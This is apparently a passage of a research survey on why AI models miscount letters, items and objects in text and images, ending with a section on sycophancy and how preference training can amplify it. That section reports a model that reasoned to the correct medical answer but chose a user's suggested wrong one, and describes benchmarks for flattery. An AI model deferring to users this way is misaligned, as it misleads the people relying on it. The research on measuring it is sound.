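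Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, studied larger transformers, with up to 459 million weights, on pictures 256 pixels wide. They let a trained model see only some of the patches in a noisy picture and measured how much worse it denoised. At high noise, the nearest patches worked at least as well as those that received the most attention. At low noise, the patches that received the most attention varied with the picture's content, and they worked clearly better than the nearest ones when the model could see only 32 of the 256 patches.

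Kamb and Ganguli trace extra limbs to the late stage of generation, when noise is low. Their explanation may not apply to transformers, which can use relevant patches farther away at that stage. The result also conflicts with Lukoianov and colleagues' simplifying assumption that a network relies on the same pixels regardless of what the picture shows, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. But Kang and colleagues measured denoising error and did not count body parts, so it is unclear whether access to distant patches is enough to prevent extra fingers.

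## Counting letters and items in text

For years, many chatbots answered that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. There are three main explanations for such miscounts. Tokenization cuts text into chunks called tokens, which hides the individual letters from the model. The model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, which may be too little for an exact count. And a model may learn to count only as far as its training examples go. A narrow view of the input does not explain the errors, because a language model's attention can reach every earlier token.

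### Three tokens instead of ten letters

A tokenizer gives frequent strings of letters their own tokens. Conde, Martínez and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025). With one token per letter, a model would need far more steps to write a sentence, and with one token per word, it would have too many options at each step. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

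Language models typically process "strawberry" as the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). The model receives a number for each token and looks up that token's embedding, a list of learned values. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to recall this from training.

Models do store some information about spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes on 16 open models while the models read a word in a sentence that contained no question about it. In every model, the probes could identify the word's first, last and most frequent letters better than clues such as its length would allow. About 70% of this information was already in the embeddings. However, the probes could detect the word's length only after the model had read a question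 about it.

To answer the strawberry question directly, the model has to do two things in one pass through its layers: add zero r's in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry", and give "3" the highest probability. If it recalled only one r in "berry", it would answer 2.

The model can instead write S, T, R, A, W, B, E, R, R, Y. Each letter then becomes a token it can read at the next step. The model still has to recall the spelling, but it no longer has to add up the r's at the same time. If it keeps a running count as it goes through the letters, it reaches 1 at the third letter, 2 at the eighth and 3 at the ninth, and then only has to repeat the last number.

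Spelling out a word without keeping a running count may not be enough to count its letters correctly. *State Stream Transformer* quotes a standard model that spelled the word correctly but still answered 2. In *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a model said "strawberry" had eight letters, then nine, and reached ten only after numbering every letter of the correct spelling.

Models can also fail at steps other than recalling the letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion weights how often a letter occurred in a word and accepted only an immediate answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Yet probes could read the count from the early and middle layers, and a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer. The models may therefore have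 computed the count but failed to output it. However, Acharya and colleagues found that a word's length and repeated letters can predict counts so well that a probe seems to find a count the model never computed. Datta and colleagues tested their probes on new words but did not compare them with a baseline that uses these features.

### What targeted examples achieve

Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 words, each labelled with its number of r's, and tested it on another 7,790. They repeated this for "a" and "m". The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

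| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.3 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.7 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.4 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.3 | 13.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the original errors therefore came from a gap in the training data. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains, so it could count them in new words made from the same tokens. That cannot be the whole explanation, because training on "r" also removed most of the errors on "m". The same training barely helped with "a", so the model had not learned a general method for counting letters.

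Researchers disagree about how much tokenization matters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on words of 4 to 10 letters. When the models counted a letter, their accuracy depended more on the word's length and the true count than on the number of tokens. Tokenization seemed to matter more when they had to locate a letter, which they did less accurately if it was inside a long token.

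*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open models for the length of a word, among other tasks. Without written reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and 46.2% of those with six or more. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. A better test compares English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into shorter pieces. Accuracy differed significantly in 25 of 197 such comparisons, and in 23 of those the models were more accurate on the random strings.

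### Models that read bytes

A model can avoid tokenization by reading text as bytes, the units in which computers store it, with one byte for each English letter. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that models with ordinary tokens spelled between 52% and 82% of words correctly, depending on their size, while byte models of matching size spelled almost all of them correctly. Both kinds scored about 99% on random strings, presumably because the tokens in such strings are short.

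Much of this advantage can also come from data. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a byte version of Olmo 3, an open language model. The original scored 56.9 on CUTE, a test of spelling and of editing words letter by letter. Further training on a mixture containing about 0.04% exercises of this kind raised the token version's score by 16 points, to 72.9. The byte version, trained on the same mixture, scored 78.6, so the change to bytes added about 6 points.

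Reading individual letters also does not teach a model to count or rearrange them. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte model spelled 97.3% of words correctly and a token model 91.5%, but both failed at least 98% of the time when asked to swap two letters. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a model with 27 billion weights to bytes, which raised its CUTE score from 75.2 to 84.0 when it answered without written reasoning. But on Chinese tasks such as counting, locating and reversing characters, the byte version scored only 25% to 37%, compared with 6% to 23% for the original. The byte version also took two to four times as many steps to write its answers.

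Byte input removes tokenization as a cause of miscounting, but the model must still learn to count. Splitting an ordinary model's input into single characters is less effective. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given this split input rebuild the words internally and work with those.

### How much a model can count in one pass

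Suppose a model reads n tokens from a vocabulary of m tokens and has to count how often the last one occurs. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, proved that a single-layer transformer can do this perfectly if the embedding dimension d is at least m. Each token's embedding can then have a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, so the sum of the embeddings gives the count of every token.

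For example, suppose there are four tokens, A to D. With four numbers per token, the sequence B D A can add up to (1, 1, 0, 1) and A C A to (2, 0, 1, 0), where the first entry is the number of A's. With only two numbers per token, the embeddings could be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). Both sequences then add up to (1, 0), although the first contains one A and the second contains two.

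Using other embeddings would only change which sequences cause the problem. Yehudai and colleagues proved that when m is at least 2d, this method's error on some inputs grows at least in proportion to √n.

A second method uses attention to pick out the matching tokens. If there are c of them, each gets 1/c of the attention, and the next part of the network has to turn 1/c back into c. Short embeddings are enough for this, but large counts produce almost identical shares. Counts of 1 and 2 give 1 and 0.5, while counts of 99 and 100 give 0.0101 and 0.0100. The number of units in that part of the network (its width) has to grow in proportion to n to tell all the counts apart.

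These results do not explain the strawberry error, because the word is short and there are only 26 letters, far fewer than the dimensions of a large model's embeddings. The limits matter more for counting arbitrary words in a long document. They also concern two particular methods in a one-layer network. For deeper networks, Yehudai and colleagues show that exact counting requires the output to change very sharply with small differences in the input, so they expect it to be practically impossible to learn.

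When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count, errors rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Longer embeddings and more layers raised the vocabulary size at which this happened but did not prevent it. Among four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion weights, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 counted much better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The training data for Qwen and Phi contained more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, but their errors still grew with sequence length. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the architecture, although tests of four small models cannot show how much the errors would fall with better data.

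### Counting past the training examples

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested whether a network that has learned to count to 50 can go on to 100. The input was a row of identical tokens, and the network had to give the running count at each one. They trained transformers on rows of 50 and also taught them the number sequence up to 100. They tried five ways of handling position. With three of them, the transformers scored 100% up to 50 and 0% from 51 to 100. With the other two, the transformers failed even within the trained range.

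One objection is that these transformers had never used the larger numbers to count anything. Chang and Bisk therefore started each count from a random number. A row might start at 45, so training covered every number up to 100 but never more than 50 items in a row. All the networks in the next table scored 100% within the trained range. The table gives the best of five runs on the 51st to 100th items.

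| Network | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rotary position encoding | 37.7% | 98.9% |
| Transformers with other encodings or none | 4.3–50.5% | 46.1–83.8% |
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with a more selective memory | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba, a newer recurrent design | 7.8% | 97.5% |

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a stored state with the same weights at every step, so adding one at the 51st item is the same operation as at the 50th. A transformer processes all the items in parallel, and the number of operations it can perform in sequence depends on how many layers it has. It can learn the counts in its training data without learning the rule for getting from one count to the next. Mamba gives up some of the flexibility of older recurrent networks so that it can train in parallel, which Chang and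 Bisk suspect is why it did worse.

The four-layer transformer that reached 98.9% failed when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows, so it had not learned to count in rows of any length. Yehudai and colleagues found a similar limit in transformers trained on sequences of 50 tokens, whose errors rose steeply as soon as the sequences exceeded that length.

Targeted data can extend the range over which a model counts accurately. When Chang and Bisk trained transformers to count one token up to 100 and another only up to 50, those with two or four layers counted the second token beyond 50 with 69% to 100% accuracy. This worked because the training data included the larger counts for the first token. Such training does not give the model a rule for counts that are absent from the data altogether.

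Good results within the trained range are also weak evidence of performance beyond it. *Position* (2024) compared three models trained on strings with equal numbers of a's and b's. All reached the same error on ordinary test strings, but they differed widely in how well they applied the rule to unfamiliar ones. The data did not determine this behavior, which depended instead on each model's inductive bias and training process.

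### Leading models with and without written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, every token adds another pass of computation, and the letters it has recalled become text it can read. Each pass is still limited, but the model can spread the work over many of them. The benefit depends on the task. In tests by Larni and colleagues, models gave the right length for 75% of words with six or more tokens when they used reasoning, and 46.2% without it. But reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognizing palindromes after four examples from 95.2% to 88.6%. No model could reliably extract text by character position from a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best score was 6.75%.

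*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now correctly count the r's in "strawberry", the best-known letter-counting failure, but it also presents evidence that developers trained some of them on that question. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini could still get variants wrong, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The researchers had looked for such errors, so these examples do not show how often they occurred.

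In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) searched systematically for the smallest problems a model gets wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 could tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even in every binary string of up to four digits, but it failed on 11000. With reasoning, it still often misjudged whether the brackets in a short string were balanced. Like the strawberry variants, these cases show that errors exist but not that they are common.

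In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how many identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas, a model can count before most of its counts are wrong. They tested 205 models without tools. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. The median rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text models accept grew about 80-fold.

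In 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without written reasoning, the median change in the counting limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Some models improved and others got worse. Dai and Fan argue that a note such as "20 so far" is useful only if the model can find the twentieth item again, and identical items have nothing to tell them apart. Reasoning did help models follow four objects through a series of swaps, where each step has a distinct description. It improved 12 of 13 models, and the median length of the series they could handle rose 4.6-fold.

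### Leaving the count to a program

A short program can count letters or items exactly. Yehudai and colleagues recommend that models use one, which avoids the limit because the network no longer has to do the counting. *StringLLM* (2024) fine-tuned three open models to solve text-processing tasks by writing code. Their average accuracy rose by 39 to 57 percentage points, while their scores on general benchmarks changed by about one point on average.

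The model still has to decide to use the program and give it the right input. Sato points out that a model may work out a small problem itself and get it wrong. With long inputs, the model may make mistakes in copying the text. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool, both copied it exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make errors. Unless the program could read the original text directly, it would count the faulty copy correctly but return the wrong answer.

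## Counting objects in pictures

A short program can count the letters in a text exactly, but a photograph contains no list of its objects, so a vision-language model has to find them, tell them apart and count them. A text-to-image model has the reverse task of drawing a given number of objects. Success at one task does not imply success at the other, and the errors have partly different causes.

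### Answering from memory instead of the picture

A model can often give the right number without counting. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so a model that recognizes a dog can answer "four" whatever the picture shows. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this shortcut with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

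Five leading models from the first half of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original versions correctly. On the altered versions, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the originals. That average overstates their counting accuracy because one of the seven tasks consisted of yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored near chance. On the six counting tasks alone, they averaged about 11%, and they gave the right number of legs for 2% of the altered animals.

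Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. The share of familiar answers fell by 40.58 points, while the share of other wrong answers rose by roughly half that much. The background evidently helps trigger the familiar answer, but the models also had trouble counting without it.

The misleading expectation can even come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes per cell rose steadily towards the centre, then changed the number in one cell. No model could have memorized these grids, yet 56% of the wrong counts for the changed cell were the number that would have fit the surrounding pattern.

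People also found some of these pictures difficult, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) therefore uses an easier test. It has 554 pairs of pictures that differ by one clearly visible edit, such as a rabbit with four ears, and most of the counts are small. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a single person would probably do slightly worse. Sixteen models, answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

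When the models got an altered picture wrong, they chose the usual number 77% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have given the usual number about a third of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to counting ability. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on ordinary pictures, with 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, where Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, scored 64.6%. Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones. The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added.

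Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were recognizing the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. A warning that some counts might be unrealistic also added 4.3 points, and written reasoning added 3.8 in the four models tested with it. These gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

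In two models whose internal activity the researchers examined, attention to the relevant parts was also 20% and 35% higher when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. Artificially strengthening that attention in 14 open models raised accuracy by 3.3 points. This is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

### How "hand" leads to "five"

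*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traced this kind of error inside a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. The researchers trained a substitute for one part of each layer. The substitute does nearly the same computation with a large set of features, only 48 of which are active at a time. Because so few are active, each feature tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as a hand or the digit 6. The researchers could then calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the activity of later ones by multiplying its own activity by the strength of its connection to them.

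Suppose the "hand" features have an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "five", while the features for individual fingers have an activity of 1 and a connection of 0.8 to "six". "Five" then receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 and "six" receives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the model answers "five" even though it received evidence of the sixth finger.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern when the model processed a picture of a hand with six fingers. The image encoder, the network that converts the picture into numbers, heavily emphasized the general concept of a hand. Features for "hand" strongly activated "five", while those for "6" fell to about the level of unrelated numbers. The model also had features that could count visually, but the stronger signal overrode them. Image generators make the reverse error when they draw six fingers after training only on hands with five.

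This is a case study of one small model, and people grouped and labelled the features by hand. It shows a plausible way that recognizing an object could lead a model to the wrong number, but not how often this happens.

### Counts that do not reach the answer

Models also miscount things that have no usual number. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on pictures of one to nine separate objects on a white background. The models got 24% to 92% of the counts right, depending on the model and the type of picture. Familiarity is an unlikely cause of these errors, because nobody expects a particular number of objects on a blank page.

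El-Shangiti and colleagues argue that the models often contain the right count but do not use it for the answer. They trained one set of probes on a model's activations to predict the true count, and another to predict the model's answer. Most types of probe did well at both tasks, and they could predict the true count from earlier layers than the model's answer.

The researchers then compared which directions in the activations the two sets of probes relied on. If the directions differ, a model can encode the correct count and still answer wrongly. For example, if the activations were just two numbers, with the first holding the true count and the second determining the answer, (6, 5) would make the model answer 5 even though it contains the correct count of 6. In the real models, the more flexible probes used nearly perpendicular directions for the two tasks, and even the simpler probes'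 directions overlapped only partly.

A probe's success doesn't prove that a model has counted. All the objects were drawn at a fixed size, so the total coloured area tends to grow with their number, and the probe might have detected area rather than number. El-Shangiti and colleagues therefore also changed the smallest model's activations directly, pushing them away from the direction for its wrong answer and towards the direction for the true count. Accuracy on one set of pictures rose from about 27% to 46%, while pushes in random directions did not help. This shows that the direction influences the answer. But the researchers had to know the true count to choose the direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had worked out the count itself.

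Their practical correction does not need the true count and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small detector, trained on labelled pictures, uses the model's activations to predict whether its first answer is wrong. When the detector predicts an error, the model receives the picture again, along with its earlier answer and a statement that this answer is definitely wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6. For four of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the table compares this method with asking again about every picture and with asking again about as many randomly chosen pictures as the detector flagged.

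| Model and pictures | First answer | Ask again about all | Ask again at random | Ask again when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 4B, varied colours and shapes | 34.6% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| InternVL2 1B, varied colours and shapes | 26.5% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, one colour, varied shapes | 67.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, real-world images | 79.9% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 88.6% |

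Asking again about every picture matched the 15.6-point gain in the first row, so the detector saved computation there but did not improve accuracy. The detector mattered more for the smallest model, which got worse when told that all its answers were wrong.

Knowing that an answer is wrong can also improve accuracy without a better count. With nine possible answers, a perfect error detector followed by a random choice among the other eight would correct one error in eight. For the smallest model in the table, that would add about 9 points, more than the 5.3 it gained, so its improvement is not evidence of a hidden count. The same calculation gives about 8 points for InternVL2 4B, whose larger gain suggests that it extracted more from the picture the second time.

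The two accounts mostly concern different errors. Familiarity explains why wrong answers about altered animals and logos cluster on one number. A general mismatch between count and answer would not explain that clustering, but it could explain errors on plain shapes. In both cases, the models seem to encode more information from the picture than they use in their answers. Probes that Vo and colleagues trained on the image encoders of vision-language models reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting pictures.

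### What more data should change

If a model gives the usual number for a familiar object instead of counting what is in the picture, training it on more ordinary photographs should not help and might strengthen the shortcut. The usual number is correct for almost all of those photographs, so the model can answer well in training without counting. A developer would need pictures in which the usual number is wrong. Even then, a model trained on five-legged dogs might only learn that dogs sometimes have five legs. To find out whether it had learned to count, the developer would have to test it on something else, such as altered logos.

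If a model represents the count but its answer doesn't reflect it, a modest amount of labelled counting data should help more than it otherwise would. Training would only have to connect the represented count to the answer, so practice with one kind of object should help with others. This explanation gives no reason to expect improvement on numbers the model does not represent. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested only counts from 1 to 9.

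There is some evidence that training models to count makes them less likely to give the familiar answer. On Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, models whose developers had explicitly trained them to count, such as Molmo 72B and Moondream 2B, averaged 36.02% accuracy, about twice that of the five leading models. They also gave the familiar answer less than half as often. However, they differ from the other models in other ways too, and they still got most of the answers wrong. Including a few pictures of altered animals with the correct counts in the prompt did not help.

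Larger models do not reliably count better either. In two families tested by Vo and colleagues, the larger models tended to do worse on altered pictures. In *CounterCount*, the larger models did better in most families, with Gemma 3 as the exception.

The most informative experiment would be to fine-tune a model on pictures with up to, say, nine objects, then test it on larger numbers and unfamiliar kinds of object. None of these three studies did this. Small transformers trained to count items in text often fail just past the largest count in their training data, which suggests but does not prove a similar limit for pictures.

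### Why current scores range from 27.5% to 98%

Models appear to count much better in some recent tests than in others. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 2,876 questions about pictures, including 131 that required counting, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. A model got credit for a question if at least one of its three answers was right.

| Model | All questions | Counting |
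|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 24.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 46.2% | 15.3% |
| Seed-Evolving | 58.4% | 26.0% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 63.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | 27.5% |

Counting had the lowest average score of the 21 abilities in the test. Su and colleagues say counting has a clear ceiling, but the table also shows that stronger models count better. The counting score rises sixfold from the weakest model to the strongest, while the overall score rises less than threefold.

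By contrast, the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Counting objects is only one of the test's 20 kinds of task, so the models could have scored much lower on counting than they did overall. The pictures can also differ greatly in difficulty. The right answer to the question about coffee mugs without steam is 4. In one *HumanSightBench* question, models must count the rings that have exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the right answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries, and Qwen-3.8 Max answered 39, 34 and 28.

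The largest difference may be how the researchers chose their questions. Su and colleagues first checked that three people could each answer a question correctly on their own within 60 seconds, with permission to zoom in. They then removed questions that models already answered well. If a model counts correctly in 950 of 1,000 pictures and the researchers discard 900 of those 950, the model scores 50% on the 100 pictures that remain. Su and colleagues do not specify which models they used for this step or how many questions it removed, so nobody can calculate an everyday error rate from the 27.5% figure.

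Kelly and colleagues instead looked for questions that people find easy and that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The best models score 96% to 98% on their test, so it still contains many questions that these models usually get right. *HumanSightBench* counts the best of three tries, which is more lenient than counting a single try, so the scoring does not explain the gap.

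The same models averaged a lower 85.8% when they had to be right every time, which is consistent with a high single-try score. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right, even four independent answers will all be right only about 89% of the time, so rare errors can add up to a drop of this size. Of the errors, 73% were attributed to visual perception. If that share held for a model that gets 3% of its answers wrong, perception errors would affect about 2% of its answers. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

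Repeating the question may not help much, because models tend to miss the same objects each time. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), 73% to 99% of the objects a model missed were absent from its answer on every repeated call, depending on the model and the type of picture. In one comparison, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of 23 errors it had made, while a different model caught 14. Telling the model not to miss anything had no measurable effect.

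In some current models, expectations still override what is visible, at least when they read text. One picture in *HumanSightBench* shows the made-up word "cirto" in a comic-style shouting bubble. GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries, and so did three other models.

On some questions that involve counting, the best models do better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out how a movement changes a scene. On questions that depend on a distance limit, such as how many objects are near another one, GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% right and people got 71.3%. The comparison is only a rough one, because people and models answered different sets of questions. These questions also require judging distances, which people may find harder than counting.

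### Drawing the requested number

Image generators make errors at much smaller numbers than 106. Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, asked 15 generators for between 1 and 15 objects, such as chairs or cats. Each generator made four pictures per prompt and succeeded if human judges found the right number of objects in at least one. Success rates were roughly 60% to 80% for 1 to 5 objects and fell to 10% to 30% for 6 to 10. For 11 to 15 objects, nearly all the generators succeeded less than 10% of the time. Imagen 3 had the best overall average, 43%.

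Guo and colleagues then tried to make the task easier by rewriting the prompts. For example, they changed a request for 12 watermelons to "3 times 4 watermelons". In other versions, they wrote the number as a sum, asked for a grid or described where the objects should go. They tested all of these on plain pictures set in a home, so the scores for the original prompts are higher here than in the main test.

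| Prompt | Average of 15 generators | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Multiplication | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Addition | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Grid | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Positions | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Every rewrite lowered the average. Of the 60 combinations of generator and rewrite, only three beat the original prompt, by at most 0.02. The paper's average of 0.39 for Imagen 3 includes the original prompt, and the four rewrites alone average 0.34.

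One possible reason is that the rewrites make the prompt harder to interpret. "3 times 4 watermelons" contains two numbers, and drawing either number of watermelons would be wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that several early generators process prompts with CLIP, a network that is poor at counting and not designed for complex instructions. CLIP's weaknesses cannot be the whole explanation, because Imagen and DALL·E 3 process prompts with language models and still miscount.

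Like models that answer questions, image generators can fall back on familiar numbers. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, extended the range to 100 objects and tested nine systems. Their score measures how close the count is to the request. For one kind of object, it is

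1 − |objects detected − objects requested| ÷ objects requested,

with a minimum of 0. A picture with 8 cats instead of 10 scores 0.8, so a high average does not mean that most pictures have exactly the right number. If the prompt asks for two kinds of object, the score averages their errors. Five cats and no dogs would therefore score only 1/6 for a request for three cats and two dogs, although the total is right.

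All the systems did much worse as the number of objects requested rose. FLUX.2, an open model, scored 0.560 on requests for up to 25 objects of one kind and 0.081 on requests for 76 to 100. CountGen, a method designed to produce exact numbers, fell from 0.692 to 0.129. These scores do not represent everyday use, because half the prompts were requests for images with flaws such as blurred, cropped or merged objects. But no system scored above 0.67 on a separate set of 243 prompts, which were more natural and all for fewer than ten objects.

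The results for counts above 50 are less reliable, because people disagreed more about the number of objects in crowded pictures and the automatic detectors' counts often differed from people's. The commercial results also cover a long period, from January 2025 to July 2026. DALL·E 3 generated the OpenAI pictures in early 2025, so they do not show how well OpenAI's later image models count.

Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple model of why large numbers are so difficult. Suppose a picture has room for M distinguishable objects, and the generator places each of n objects in one of these spaces at random. Two objects in the same space merge into one. When n is small compared with M, the expected number of objects lost is about

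n(n − 1) ÷ 2M,

which is the number of possible pairs divided by the number of spaces. With 200 spaces, a request for 10 objects loses about 0.2 on average, while a request for 40 loses nearly 4. Four times as many objects lead to roughly 16 times the loss.

The loss shrinks if the generator sometimes specifically selects an empty space, falling to about a quarter when it does so with a probability of 0.75. A regular layout should therefore help, and requests for a grid scored higher on average (0.45) than requests for a scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32). Asking for a grid was also the least harmful of Guo and colleagues' rewrites, but it still did worse than the original prompt.

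The model explains why objects go missing, but not why generators sometimes draw too many. Grids may also score better for other reasons, such as larger objects or simpler backgrounds that make detection easier. If merging is the cause, a larger canvas should help only when it makes room for more separate objects, and enlarging a finished picture should not help.

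## Where sycophancy comes from and why filtering the data does not remove it

A language model can identify the right answer and still give the wrong one because a user suggested it, much as a vision-language model may report the usual number of fingers even when its internal activity registers an extra one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about what raises the risk of lung cancer. The user had added that, according to a leading expert, the answer was saturated fat. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, recalled the relevant study in its written reasoning and identified the right option, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but then chose saturated fat because the user had said so. Since its reasoning already contained the right answer, more medical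 training data would probably not have prevented the error.

### How researchers measure it

To test whether a model defers to users on factual questions, researchers ask a question with a known answer, then object when the model gets it right. The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. Researchers can also put a wrong suggestion in the question, as in the lung cancer example, and compare the answers with those to the same question without the suggestion. If a model picks the suggested option 6% of the time without the suggestion and 15% of the time with it, the suggestion accounts for 9 percentage points.

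Opinion questions need a different test because they have no known answer. In a widely used set of questions by Perez and colleagues (2022), a user describes their background and beliefs, and the model chooses between two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology. A model that ignored this description would match the user's view about half the time.

Tests for flattery and excessive reassurance use open-ended requests for advice. One of them, ELEPHANT, includes 2,000 online posts whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong. An AI judge checks whether the model's reply comforts the poster, avoids direct guidance or accepts the poster's version of events.

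A good score on one of these tests does not guarantee a good score on the others. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found no consistent evidence that giving in to users on facts shares an internal mechanism with overpraising their work or validating their moral views. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall score may agree with users for different reasons and need different fixes.

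Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore built a grader that first classifies the user's claim, for instance as valid, contested or false, and then classifies the response. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the response should have challenged the claim. On 299 examples that three of the researchers had also labelled, the grader matched the majority label 92% of the time.

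### How training can amplify a mild preference

The best-known explanation of sycophancy is that it comes from human preferences. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic responses. Yang, Zehr and colleagues write in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that later papers widely repeated this explanation but rarely tested it against earlier stages of training.

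*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows how such a preference could grow during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback increases a model's average reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose that only two responses are possible, agreeing with a user's false belief or correcting it. Let p₀ be the original probability of agreeing, p the new one, and g the amount by which the reward for agreeing exceeds the reward for correcting. Training then maximizes

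p·g − β[p ln(p ÷ p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p₀))].

The expression in brackets measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the cost of moving them. At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) + g ÷ β.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(g ÷ β). If the model agrees 20% of the time at first, its odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. With g = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, so the model agrees about 65% of the time. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so it would be 4 in this example.

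A reward gap of 0.5 can come from a fairly mild preference. In the standard method of training reward models, a gap of g means people choose the higher-rated response with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−g)), which is 62% for g = 0.5. Training on the choices of people who favour agreement only 62% of the time could more than triple how often the model agrees.

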